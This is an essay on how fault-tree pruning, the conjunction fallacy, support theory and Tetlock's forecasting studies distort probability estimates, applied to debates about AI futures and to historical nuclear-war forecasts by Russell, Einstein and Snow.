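In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a machine into branches. Their tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and say how many belonged under each branch.

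Some of the mechanics saw a tree with three branches missing. They should have counted all the causes on those branches under "all other problems", but they increased that branch's probability by only about half as much as they should have. This tendency to give the catch-all branch too little probability when a list leaves out specific branches is called pruning bias. College students showed it too, and it was much larger among people who were not mechanics.

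Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics who see the full tree assign 40 of the 100 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems". Mechanics who see the tree without those branches should assign 48 cases to "all other problems". If they move only half of the 40 cases there, it gets 28. The other 20 go to the remaining branches, such as the battery, even though the mechanics have no new information about batteries.

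Adding Savage's "something else" makes a list logically complete, but the mechanics' list had such an entry and they still gave it too little probability. A writer who divides 100% among extinction, dictatorship, abundance and "anything else" may therefore give the last entry much less than its contents would get if described one by one.

A difference between two groups doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, and the full tree may also have misled people. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two, though adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Dividing a cause can therefore make it look more common, so a longer list isn't always better.

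### Why "something else" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind. The second is ambiguity. If a cause could belong under two headings and one is removed, people may file it under the other instead of under "all other problems". The third is credibility. People may trust that whoever drew up the tree included everything important.

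The bias would be fairly reasonable if people trusted the tree's designers to have considered the missing possibilities and rejected them. Someone reading a scenario by an AI researcher might make the same assumption about missing futures. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but credibility caused none of the underestimation. Availability was a general problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the designers couldn't remove it. Ambiguity is hard to remove from writing about AI, where "loss of control" can cover almost any future in which machines make the important decisions.

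In Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. This fits the results for mechanics, but it is only mildly reassuring about AI experts, who have never seen a superintelligence and so lack the kind of experience mechanics get from seeing many cars that won't start.

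Ofir found that an obvious remedy, having people think of other possibilities before they estimate anything, can backfire. People who had to list more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to list fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare. Further experiments indicated that people with little knowledge relied on how easy it felt to recall reasons, while people with more knowledge relied on the reasons themselves. If the same is true of estimates about AI, asking a newcomer for ten alternatives to extinction and dictatorship could leave them more convinced that there are none. Asking for two or three might work better.

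The number of possibilities people consider can also affect the probability they give each one. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which builds on work by Fox and Rottenstreich, gives the example of someone who knows nothing about next week's weather. If asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day, this person may think of two answers, yes and no, and start from a probability of one half. If asked whether Sunday will be hotter than all the other days, they may think of seven days and start from one seventh. Similarly, someone asked "Will AI kill everyone?" may start from one half, and someone given a list of three endings may start from one third for each. Good evidence should soon move people away from these starting points, but there is little direct evidence about superintelligence.

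### Adding a cause to an outcome

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a plausible cause to an event often leads people to make this error.

In April 1982, a group of 245 Canadian students estimated the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half about a California earthquake causing such a flood. An earthquake is only one way for such a flood to happen, but the students asked about it gave the higher estimate.

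That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added in the other version | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people | California earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
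| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil than for Poland because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption already thinks of high prices. They found a similar effect with a crime story. They described a convicted smuggler under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding added that he did so "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked it as more likely. The second version is narrower because it excludes killing the employee out of revenge or in self-defence.

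From several such problems, they concluded that adding a cause tends to raise an outcome's judged probability when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. The causes in a good AI scenario often have all three qualities. For example, few readers of *AI 2027* would have thought of the peace deal in its race ending. The deal explains how one AI could gain control of both countries, so it may make extinction seem more probable even to a reader who thinks the deal unlikely.

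### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

Nobody in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of a question. The people who read about Poland learned of one way relations might collapse, and the others might have raised their estimates if they had thought of it. On this reading, those who read about Poland may have been right, and the others lacked imagination. Tversky and Kahneman use the word "fallacy" only when the same person compares the two statements directly and ranks them in the wrong order.

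This objection is also a defence of scenarios, since a story can show readers a route they had missed. Readers who accept the defence should consider the ending at least as probable as the story. But someone who overlooked a route to extinction has probably overlooked routes to other endings too, and a story about extinction won't show them those. It is therefore still a mistake to raise the probability of only the ending that has a story.

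People also make the error when they see both statements. In the best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she was concerned about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the personality sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right. Physicians made the error too, despite their medical training. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

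Some psychologists think the Linda result is mostly about language. "Bank teller" might suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist". People may also use "probable" to mean something like "believable". Misunderstanding probably explains some of the answers, but Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in bets that didn't mention probability. They offered students $25 if the sequence they picked turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About two-thirds picked green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green, although the shorter one must appear whenever the longer one does. The share was about the same whether the money was real or hypothetical.

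But the wording of a question can greatly reduce the error. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. The share fell to 11% when students first had to say how many of the men were over 55.

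Counting makes it easier to see that one group contains another, so it might help to ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI kills everyone, and in how many it does so after a US–China peace deal. But counting doesn't help people think of a group that the question leaves out. The mechanics were already counting cases out of 100, and they still assigned too few to "all other problems".

### Support theory

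Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a single account of why the description of an event changes its judged probability. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not B, when exactly one of them must be, is:

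P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is that a general description usually has less support than its parts have in total. For example, "homicide" usually has less support than "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger" added together. Describing the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or simply draw attention to the parts. As a result, a possibility seems more probable when it is described in parts, and the probabilities people give the parts add up to more than the probability they give the whole. This is called the unpacking effect. Unpacking the alternatives makes the original possibility seem less probable.

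Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking 196 Stanford students to write down the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of married couples in the United States with exactly that many children. The three most accurate students would win $10 each. The average estimates for zero to nine children should have added up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 199%. The students overestimated every category except childless couples.

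This problem also occurs with larger numbers. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), a study of how people judge causes of death, found that people overestimate small frequencies, underestimate large ones, and exaggerate certain specific causes. Overestimating several rare family sizes would push the total above 100%, but the average estimates for zero, one, two and three children were each above 25% and together came to 145%.

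Each student estimated only one number, so nobody saw that the total was impossible. The same can happen in public debate about AI when one writer estimates the chance of extinction, another the chance of dictatorship and a third the chance of abundance. If their estimates add up to more than 100%, the three writers may disagree about the facts, but each may also have given too little weight to the other outcomes.

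Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found that some evidence pushes the total of people's probabilities further above 100%. They told 115 people at Stanford that every student in question was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and asked them to judge the chance of each major from a course the student had taken. The probabilities should have summed to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people gave totals that low. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was an unusual choice for them, such as modern physics.

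A statistics course fits all four majors, so it made each of them seem more likely. By the rules of probability, they can't all become more likely when it is already certain that one of them is correct. Koehler and colleagues' explanation is that when the evidence for economics is strong, people are less inclined to break "not economics" down into the other three majors and consider the evidence for each. News of a large advance in AI could have a similar effect, because it fits extinction, dictatorship and abundance equally well. Someone who read the news and judged each outcome separately might raise their estimates of all three by more than the news justifies.

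Other researchers have found totals above 100% among physicians and options traders, so the effect isn't limited to students. Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to exactly 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments with totals both above and below that. The theory's predictions are more useful when there are several possibilities, as there usually are in arguments about the future.

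### Seven marbles in a row

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets on drawing marbles from a bag. After each draw, the marble went back into the bag.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
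| Draw red at least once in seven tries, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven draws. In both cases they chose the bet they were less likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of red on any one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough for the number of draws.

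This is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an outcome into many stages makes it look too unlikely, because Bar-Hillel's participants weren't multiplying probabilities. People tend to overestimate the probability of a story when every event in it seems likely, but they may underestimate it when they write down a moderate probability for each event and multiply. Yudkowsky has warned about both errors. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, published years before he wrote about Trump's nomination, he asked readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

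Whether people overestimate or underestimate an outcome depends on how it comes about, so the experiment doesn't support either side in the argument over AI risk. Readers of a vivid story may overestimate the chance of extinction if it requires a long series of events, as in Carlsmith's chain, but underestimate it if it could happen by any of many individually unlikely routes, as Soares believes.

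People can make the same error when they judge plans. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1983 that judging probabilities by constructing scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan to succeed, because success needs a series of steps that are each likely, while failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. Readers may find each step of the AI Futures Project's Plan A believable and therefore overestimate the chance that the whole plan will work.

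### How the effects add up

Readers judge a future more likely when a writer describes it in detail, and less likely when the writer leaves it unnamed. Support theory can show how large the combined effect might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction, dictatorship and abundance each have a support of 10, and that six other futures each have a support of 5 when a writer describes them separately. Suppose also that grouping the six under "something else" halves their combined support, and that a detailed story doubles the support for extinction.

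| How the writer presents the futures | Extinction | Dictatorship | Abundance | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine described separately | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Six grouped as "something else" | 22% | 22% | 22% | 33% |
| The same, with a story about extinction | 36% | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| The same, with "something else" left out | 50% | 25% | 25% | – |

The probability of extinction triples from the first row to the last without any new evidence about AI. A story about abundance would raise the probability of abundance in the same way. Futures in which AI changes society slowly are especially likely to be grouped under "something else", because there are many of them and few make good stories.

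The effects outside the laboratory could be smaller or much larger. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't show how common such errors are in everyday life. Most participants were students who spent a few minutes on questions that didn't matter to them. People who write about AI may spend years on a subject and hear from many critics, which should reduce the bias. But they can't compare their answers with a long record of cases, as a mechanic can. Their stories also run to many pages, whereas the laboratory versions usually added a single clause.

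Even results that replicate can be misleading. One group of researchers reported that people judge an event more likely when it comes from a large category than from a small one. Another group repeated the work in eleven studies with over ten times as many participants. They replicated three of the five original experiments, but the effect shrank or disappeared when they fixed problems with the instructions and the way people gave their answers. Pruning bias and the unpacking effect have more varied support, since researchers have found them with different subjects and questions, but we can still only guess how large they are in a long argument about AI.

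Unpacking can also favour sceptics. The chain by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ends with five events that could derail transformative AGI before 2043, and their numbers imply a 62% chance that at least one of them would. A reader asked only whether something will derail AI progress might give a much lower figure. Listing the events may have reminded them of real dangers, or it may have made delay seem more likely than it is. One test would be to list the things that could speed AI up in equal detail and see whether the estimate stays near 62%.

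## Experiments with political experts and tournament forecasters

Professional political analysts resemble people who write about AI more than the students in most of those laboratory experiments do, because the analysts know their field and publicly defend theories about it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested such experts for decades, found that expertise does little to stop them overlooking possibilities, and that experts who try hard to imagine more possibilities can end up making worse forecasts.

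### New paths to the same result

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about moments when history almost went otherwise. The correlational part of the work compared the answers of experts with different outlooks. Those most committed to a theory of world politics were the most likely to reject these near misses, often by inventing a new path back to the result they expected. For example, someone who thinks great-power rivalry made the First World War unavoidable can grant that Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have survived his visit to Sarajevo, but argue that another crisis would soon have started the war.

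That reply may be right, since nobody can rerun 1914. The correlation also doesn't show that commitment to a theory causes the rejection, because people who see few accidents in history may be drawn to theories that leave little to chance. But if an expert can always supply another path to the same outcome, no near miss will count against the theory.

Soares's argument that most paths lead to AI ruin has the same form, and it may still be true. It matters when the author described the other paths. An author who lists five paths to an outcome in advance should become less confident when events rule out three of them. If the author instead adds a new path whenever an old one is ruled out, and never changes the estimate, then the estimate doesn't depend on the paths.

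### Peace and war in the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock and Lebow also ran an experiment with 76 experts on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group judged how probable a peaceful ending had been, and another judged how probable war had been. The two probabilities should have added up to 1, but they came to 1.19. When the same person answered both questions in succession, the total was only 1.04.

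An excess of 0.19 is large enough to change how dangerous the crisis looks. If the first group had put peace at 70%, for instance, the second would have put war at 49% instead of 30%. The excess is also larger than support theory predicts for two possibilities. Being asked about one outcome probably led each group to think of reasons for it.

Asking both questions removed about four-fifths of the excess. This supports estimating both catastrophe and survival, though the two estimates can add up to nearly 1 and still be inaccurate.

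In a second experiment, Tetlock and Lebow had experts break the alternatives to what happened into more specific histories. The experts then judged those alternatives more probable, consistent with the unpacking effect. Nobody knows how probable the alternatives were, so the experts may have underestimated them before unpacking or overestimated them after. Forecasts are more useful for settling this, because researchers can score them once the outcomes are known.

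### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock collected such forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, his two-decade study followed 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

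The experts usually had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but their forecasts were barely more accurate than assigning a one-third probability to each of three outcomes, as Collins recounts in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. They did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates but worse than simple rules that project the recent past into the future. Knowing a subject well raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

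The experts' style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes forecast better and learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the odds each expert had stated earlier to work out how far the expert's probability estimate should have moved after an unexpected result. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If the evidence called for dropping from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 70%.

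Both groups tended to calculate the odds as if their own view of the world were certainly correct. The full calculation has two parts:

P(event) = P(view right) × P(event | view right) + P(view wrong) × P(event | view wrong)

Suppose a writer is 80% confident in the theory that no balance among AI powers can last. The writer puts the probability of a single winner at 95% if the theory is right and 40% if it is wrong. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 84%. A writer who reports 95% has left out the 20% chance that the theory is wrong.

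Experts whose forecasts had failed often said that they had nearly been right, but few said the same about other people's failed forecasts. So committed experts who reject claims that history nearly went differently can accept such claims when defending a prediction. Some hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period. They thought irreversible trends made the long-run shape of the world clear, even though particular events were hard to foresee. Arguments that the future has only a few attractors use the same reasoning. But the hedgehogs disagreed about where the trends were leading, so at most a few of them could be right.

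Averaging all the hedgehogs' forecasts cancelled out extreme errors in opposite directions. The average was more accurate than about 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. A reader may therefore learn more from several committed writers who disagree than from any one of them, but only if their errors differ. Writers on AI who read and cite each other may make the same errors.

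### Imagining the end of Canada

Consultants often advise overconfident clients to imagine a wider range of futures. Tetlock tried this with his experts, asking about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he had them consider more than whether the province would secede. They gave a probability to each of various combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

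Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada added up to about 1. Afterwards the total averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. The economist Bryan Caplan notes (Econlib, 2006) that the experts had raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen, and that foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected. Specialists probably know enough to make almost any sequence of events sound plausible. Tetlock's explanation is that as the details accumulate, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

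People usually finish an exercise of this kind by adjusting their probabilities to add up to 100%. Tetlock's foxes did this too, but their probabilities didn't return to the original values, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. An example with invented numbers shows why the adjustment isn't enough. An expert starts with an 85% chance that Canada holds together and a 15% chance that it breaks up. After imagining many ways it could break up, the expert gives them probabilities that total 70%, but still puts the chance of staying together at 85%. Rescaling the two figures to total 100% leaves a 45% chance of a break-up, three times the original estimate.

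The Brier score measures how much such a change reduces accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Canada held together, so a forecast of 15% scores 0.15², or about 0.02, and one of 45% scores 0.45², or about 0.20.

Hedgehogs did better in this exercise because they dismissed the strange scenarios, but this worked partly because Canada survived. If Quebec had seceded, the foxes' higher estimates would have looked wise. Two topics are also too few to show that imagining change usually makes forecasts worse. Probabilities that total 2.09 are a more definite failure, since they can't be right whatever happens.

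### Teaching people to use scenarios

Scenarios did better in a later experiment. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups, one of which built randomized experiments into its entry. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree estimated the chances of 199 events, such as the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. They could update their estimates until a question closed, which took 102 days on average and never much more than a year.

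The first year began with 2,246 participants. Of these, 653 traded in prediction markets, and Mellers and colleagues randomly divided the other 1,593 among nine conditions, with about 177 people in each. The conditions combined three training options (scenario training, probability training or none) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams that discussed the questions). Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

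In scenario training, participants practised generating new futures, considering more possibilities and drawing decision trees. They also learned to avoid predicting too much change and to keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 1. Probability training covered comparing events with similar past cases, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence.

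The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts participants made in each question's first week. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores run from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

| How participants worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
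| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, scenario training improved accuracy modestly compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. But in the last week of a question, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams, while teams with probability training scored 0.19. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year, so the comparison between the two depends on a single year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of probability training, which targeted common errors, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments.

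Tetlock, who was also part of the tournament team, had seen scenarios harm forecasts in the Canadian exercise. The most obvious difference is that the tournament participants learned about the two side effects of scenarios seen in that exercise, which were giving probabilities that add up to more than 1 and overpredicting change. But they also answered many short questions, received scores and could revise their forecasts, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.

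Probability training could also make a forecast worse. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the usual frequency over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44, while untrained people working alone did slightly better at 1.31. A single question is weak evidence about the training, but this one shows how relying on past frequencies can lead to large errors when something unusual happens.

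### Using imagination without inflating it

People who imagine too few outcomes find the expected one inevitable, but imagining many can lead them to overestimate the probability of each. Advice to be more open-minded therefore doesn't suit every reader. A hedgehog who has only considered extinction may benefit from a list of alternatives, while someone who gives each of sixty possible futures a 3% chance has assigned a total probability of 180%.

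Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining the two approaches by creating plausible futures and then judging how probable each one is. Based on the Canadian exercise, forecasters could take the precaution of writing down probabilities for a few broad outcomes before reading or inventing any stories, then comparing them with their estimates afterwards. If their estimate of the chance of a dictatorship has risen from 10% to 30%, they should be able to name what they learned. Finding a route they had never considered, with a reason to think it likely, might justify some of the rise, but spending an hour picturing the dictator would not. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, though each step addresses an error the experts made.

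Dividing the expected outcome as finely as the surprising ones would also help. Tetlock's experts imagined many ways for Canada to break up, but it could also have stayed together in many ways, such as after a narrow referendum defeat for the separatists, a new constitutional deal or a collapse in separatist support.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The tournament offers little direct evidence about questions that take decades to settle. Its most accurate participants, whom Mellers and colleagues called superforecasters, made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, while people working alone made 1.4. Much of their skill may lie in following the news and updating their forecasts, which can't help someone who has to decide now based on a forecast for 2050. Participants who said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open were also right only about 70% of the time,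 compared with about 90% in the final fifth.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored much longer forecasts after 25 years. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, predicting whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whether particular borders would change. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 1 and average the forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years.

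| Topic | Cases that changed within 25 years | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than educated generalists, and not simply because they predicted proliferation more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Experts on borders did no better than generalists, but both groups beat a rule that always predicted the true overall frequency of border changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

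So some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but to give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about conditions that change slowly and have known causes. The period also turned out to be fairly calm. The samples were tiny, with four weapons experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, which led them to answer zero in 65% of forecasts.

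Some questions about AI resemble the ones about nuclear weapons. For example, a country that wants to make its own advanced chips needs years of visible construction, so specialists may be good at judging its progress. The question of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is different, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

A long horizon adds an arithmetical problem. If an event has the same probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

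1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a constant 1% chance of happening each year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. As the period grew longer, most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates by less than a constant annual risk would imply.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. This case is the most similar to forecasting an AI catastrophe, because forecasters had no recent examples to count.

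| Period from 1997 | Weapons experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the experts earned better scores. But the experts' average estimate of an 11% chance of war and the other average of 18% imply 89% and 82% chances of no nuclear war. Twenty-five years without one therefore favour the experts' estimate by a factor of only 0.89 / 0.82, or about 1.09. Similarly, a decade without an AI catastrophe would barely help anyone choose between estimates of 5% and 10% for that decade.

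Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007. The experts would then have done worse than the non-experts, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73, so their better actual record depends on no such war having happened.

For threats of this kind, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more than the Brier score does for dismissing something that then happens. It equals −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a catastrophe occurs after one person gave it 10% and another gave it 1%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, while their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. A forecaster who leaves an outcome off the list has given it a probability of zero, so the logarithmic penalty is infinite if it happens.

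## Earlier either-or forecasts and how they turned out

People made either-or forecasts, which allow only two or very few outcomes, long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and some are now old enough to check. To check one, a reader needs to know exactly which outcomes the forecaster allowed, by what date, and why the forecaster ruled out any others.

### One world or none

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August, three days after Hiroshima. He concluded that "either war or civilization must end". Only the United States could make atomic bombs at the time, but Russell expected the Soviet Union and Britain to build their own soon, and he thought countries would probably fight over uranium as they had fought over oil. He predicted that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would wipe out every large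 city, laboratory and centre of government. The survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, and would lack the skill to make more bombs.

Russell saw three ways to avoid atomic destruction or recover from it. Countries could hand all their bombs and uranium to an international authority, though he feared this was utopian. The United States could use its brief monopoly to make everyone else disarm, though this would take one or two short wars. Or a single power might emerge from the next world war strong enough to impose peace. All three put the bomb under one authority. Instead, several hostile countries have kept their bombs for decades without using them, an outcome he did not consider.

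The omission affected his advice. The Spectator (1947) described a talk in which Russell proposed that a federation of "good nations" should tell the others to join a world government or face force. *Russell and Preventive War* points out that many critics have missed that this policy was conditional, since it meant threatening war and fighting only if the threat failed. But it also records that in 1959 he said he had been prepared to fight if the Soviets had not given in. A war to establish world government is much easier to justify for someone who believes the only alternative is the end of civilization than for someone who thinks a nuclear stalemate is also possible.

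Many of the scientists who built the bomb saw the same choice. In 1946 their organization, the Federation of American Scientists, published *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback that sold 100,000 copies. Albert Einstein wrote in it that there was "only one way out", an organization above all countries that would make it impossible for them to wage war. He believed that war was inevitable as long as sovereign nations had great power, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. He also had no hope of a gradual transition. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes him as saying that the United States would keep the bomb secret during the "little steps", without convincing the countries that lacked it.

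Some of the scientists' technical forecasts were very good. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, the chemist Irving Langmuir thought the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb in three years, while the general in charge of the American project had told a Senate committee it would take 20 to 60. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about three and a half years later. The political forecasts were worse. Harold Urey, another chemist, thought Americans would lose their liberties under a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell.

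In the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), Ivan Oelrich credits the original book with foreseeing cruise missiles and the difficulty of missile defence. But none of its contributors foresaw a Cold War between two blocs. They pictured many wary nuclear powers in shifting alliances, as before the First World War, and expected deterrence to be much weaker than it seems to have been.

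Einstein (1950), in *Arms Can Bring No Security*, wrote that every step in the arms race seemed an "unavoidable consequence" of the one before, with "general annihilation" at the end. He was right about the next steps. The United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs, then long-range missiles, then tens of thousands of warheads. But these steps also made each side better able to strike back after an attack, which made starting a war more dangerous. Einstein accounted for how the arms race would make a war more destructive, but gave too little weight to how it would make each side less willing to start one.

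Governments also took the little steps that Einstein had dismissed. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963, signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and limited some missiles in 1972, and they remained sovereign throughout. Luck helped too. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A different officer might have reported an attack, so the standoff may have been less stable than its length suggests.

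Mutual deterrence was foreseeable. George Orwell, writing in Partisan Review's series *Future of Socialism* (1947), listed the possibility that fear of the bomb would stop everyone from using it. He thought this the worst outcome, because it would divide the world among two or three superstates that nobody could conquer or overthrow, with slavery at the bottom of each. The standoff did occur, but most of the consequences he expected from it did not.

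### Deadlines and "a matter of time"

Russell's 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind* predicted that, unless something unforeseeable intervened, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of the three had happened by 2021, as UnHerd (2021) noted. The exception for unforeseeable events was a catch-all for other outcomes. Russell treated it as a formality, although Orwell had already described an outcome that belonged in it in 1947.

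In 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that China and several other countries would have nuclear weapons within six years. He predicted that with so many bombs held by so many countries, some would go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. He argued that an arms agreement was risky because the other side might break it, but that continuing the arms race made disaster certain.

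The arms race continued, but in the ten years to 1970 no nuclear bomb exploded by accident or in war. The closest thing to Snow's forecast happened in 1966, when an American bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Snow was right that accidents would happen, but he was wrong about how many countries would build bombs by 1970, and he gave too little weight to the safeguards that keep an accident from becoming a nuclear explosion.

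The record counts heavily against a forecast as confident as Snow's, but much less against a milder one. Suppose that by "certainty" he meant a 95% chance within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 26% a year, and the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without an explosion would be less than one in 300 million. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding an explosion over that period would be about 52%. So someone can think Snow was badly wrong and still believe that nuclear war is almost certain over several centuries.

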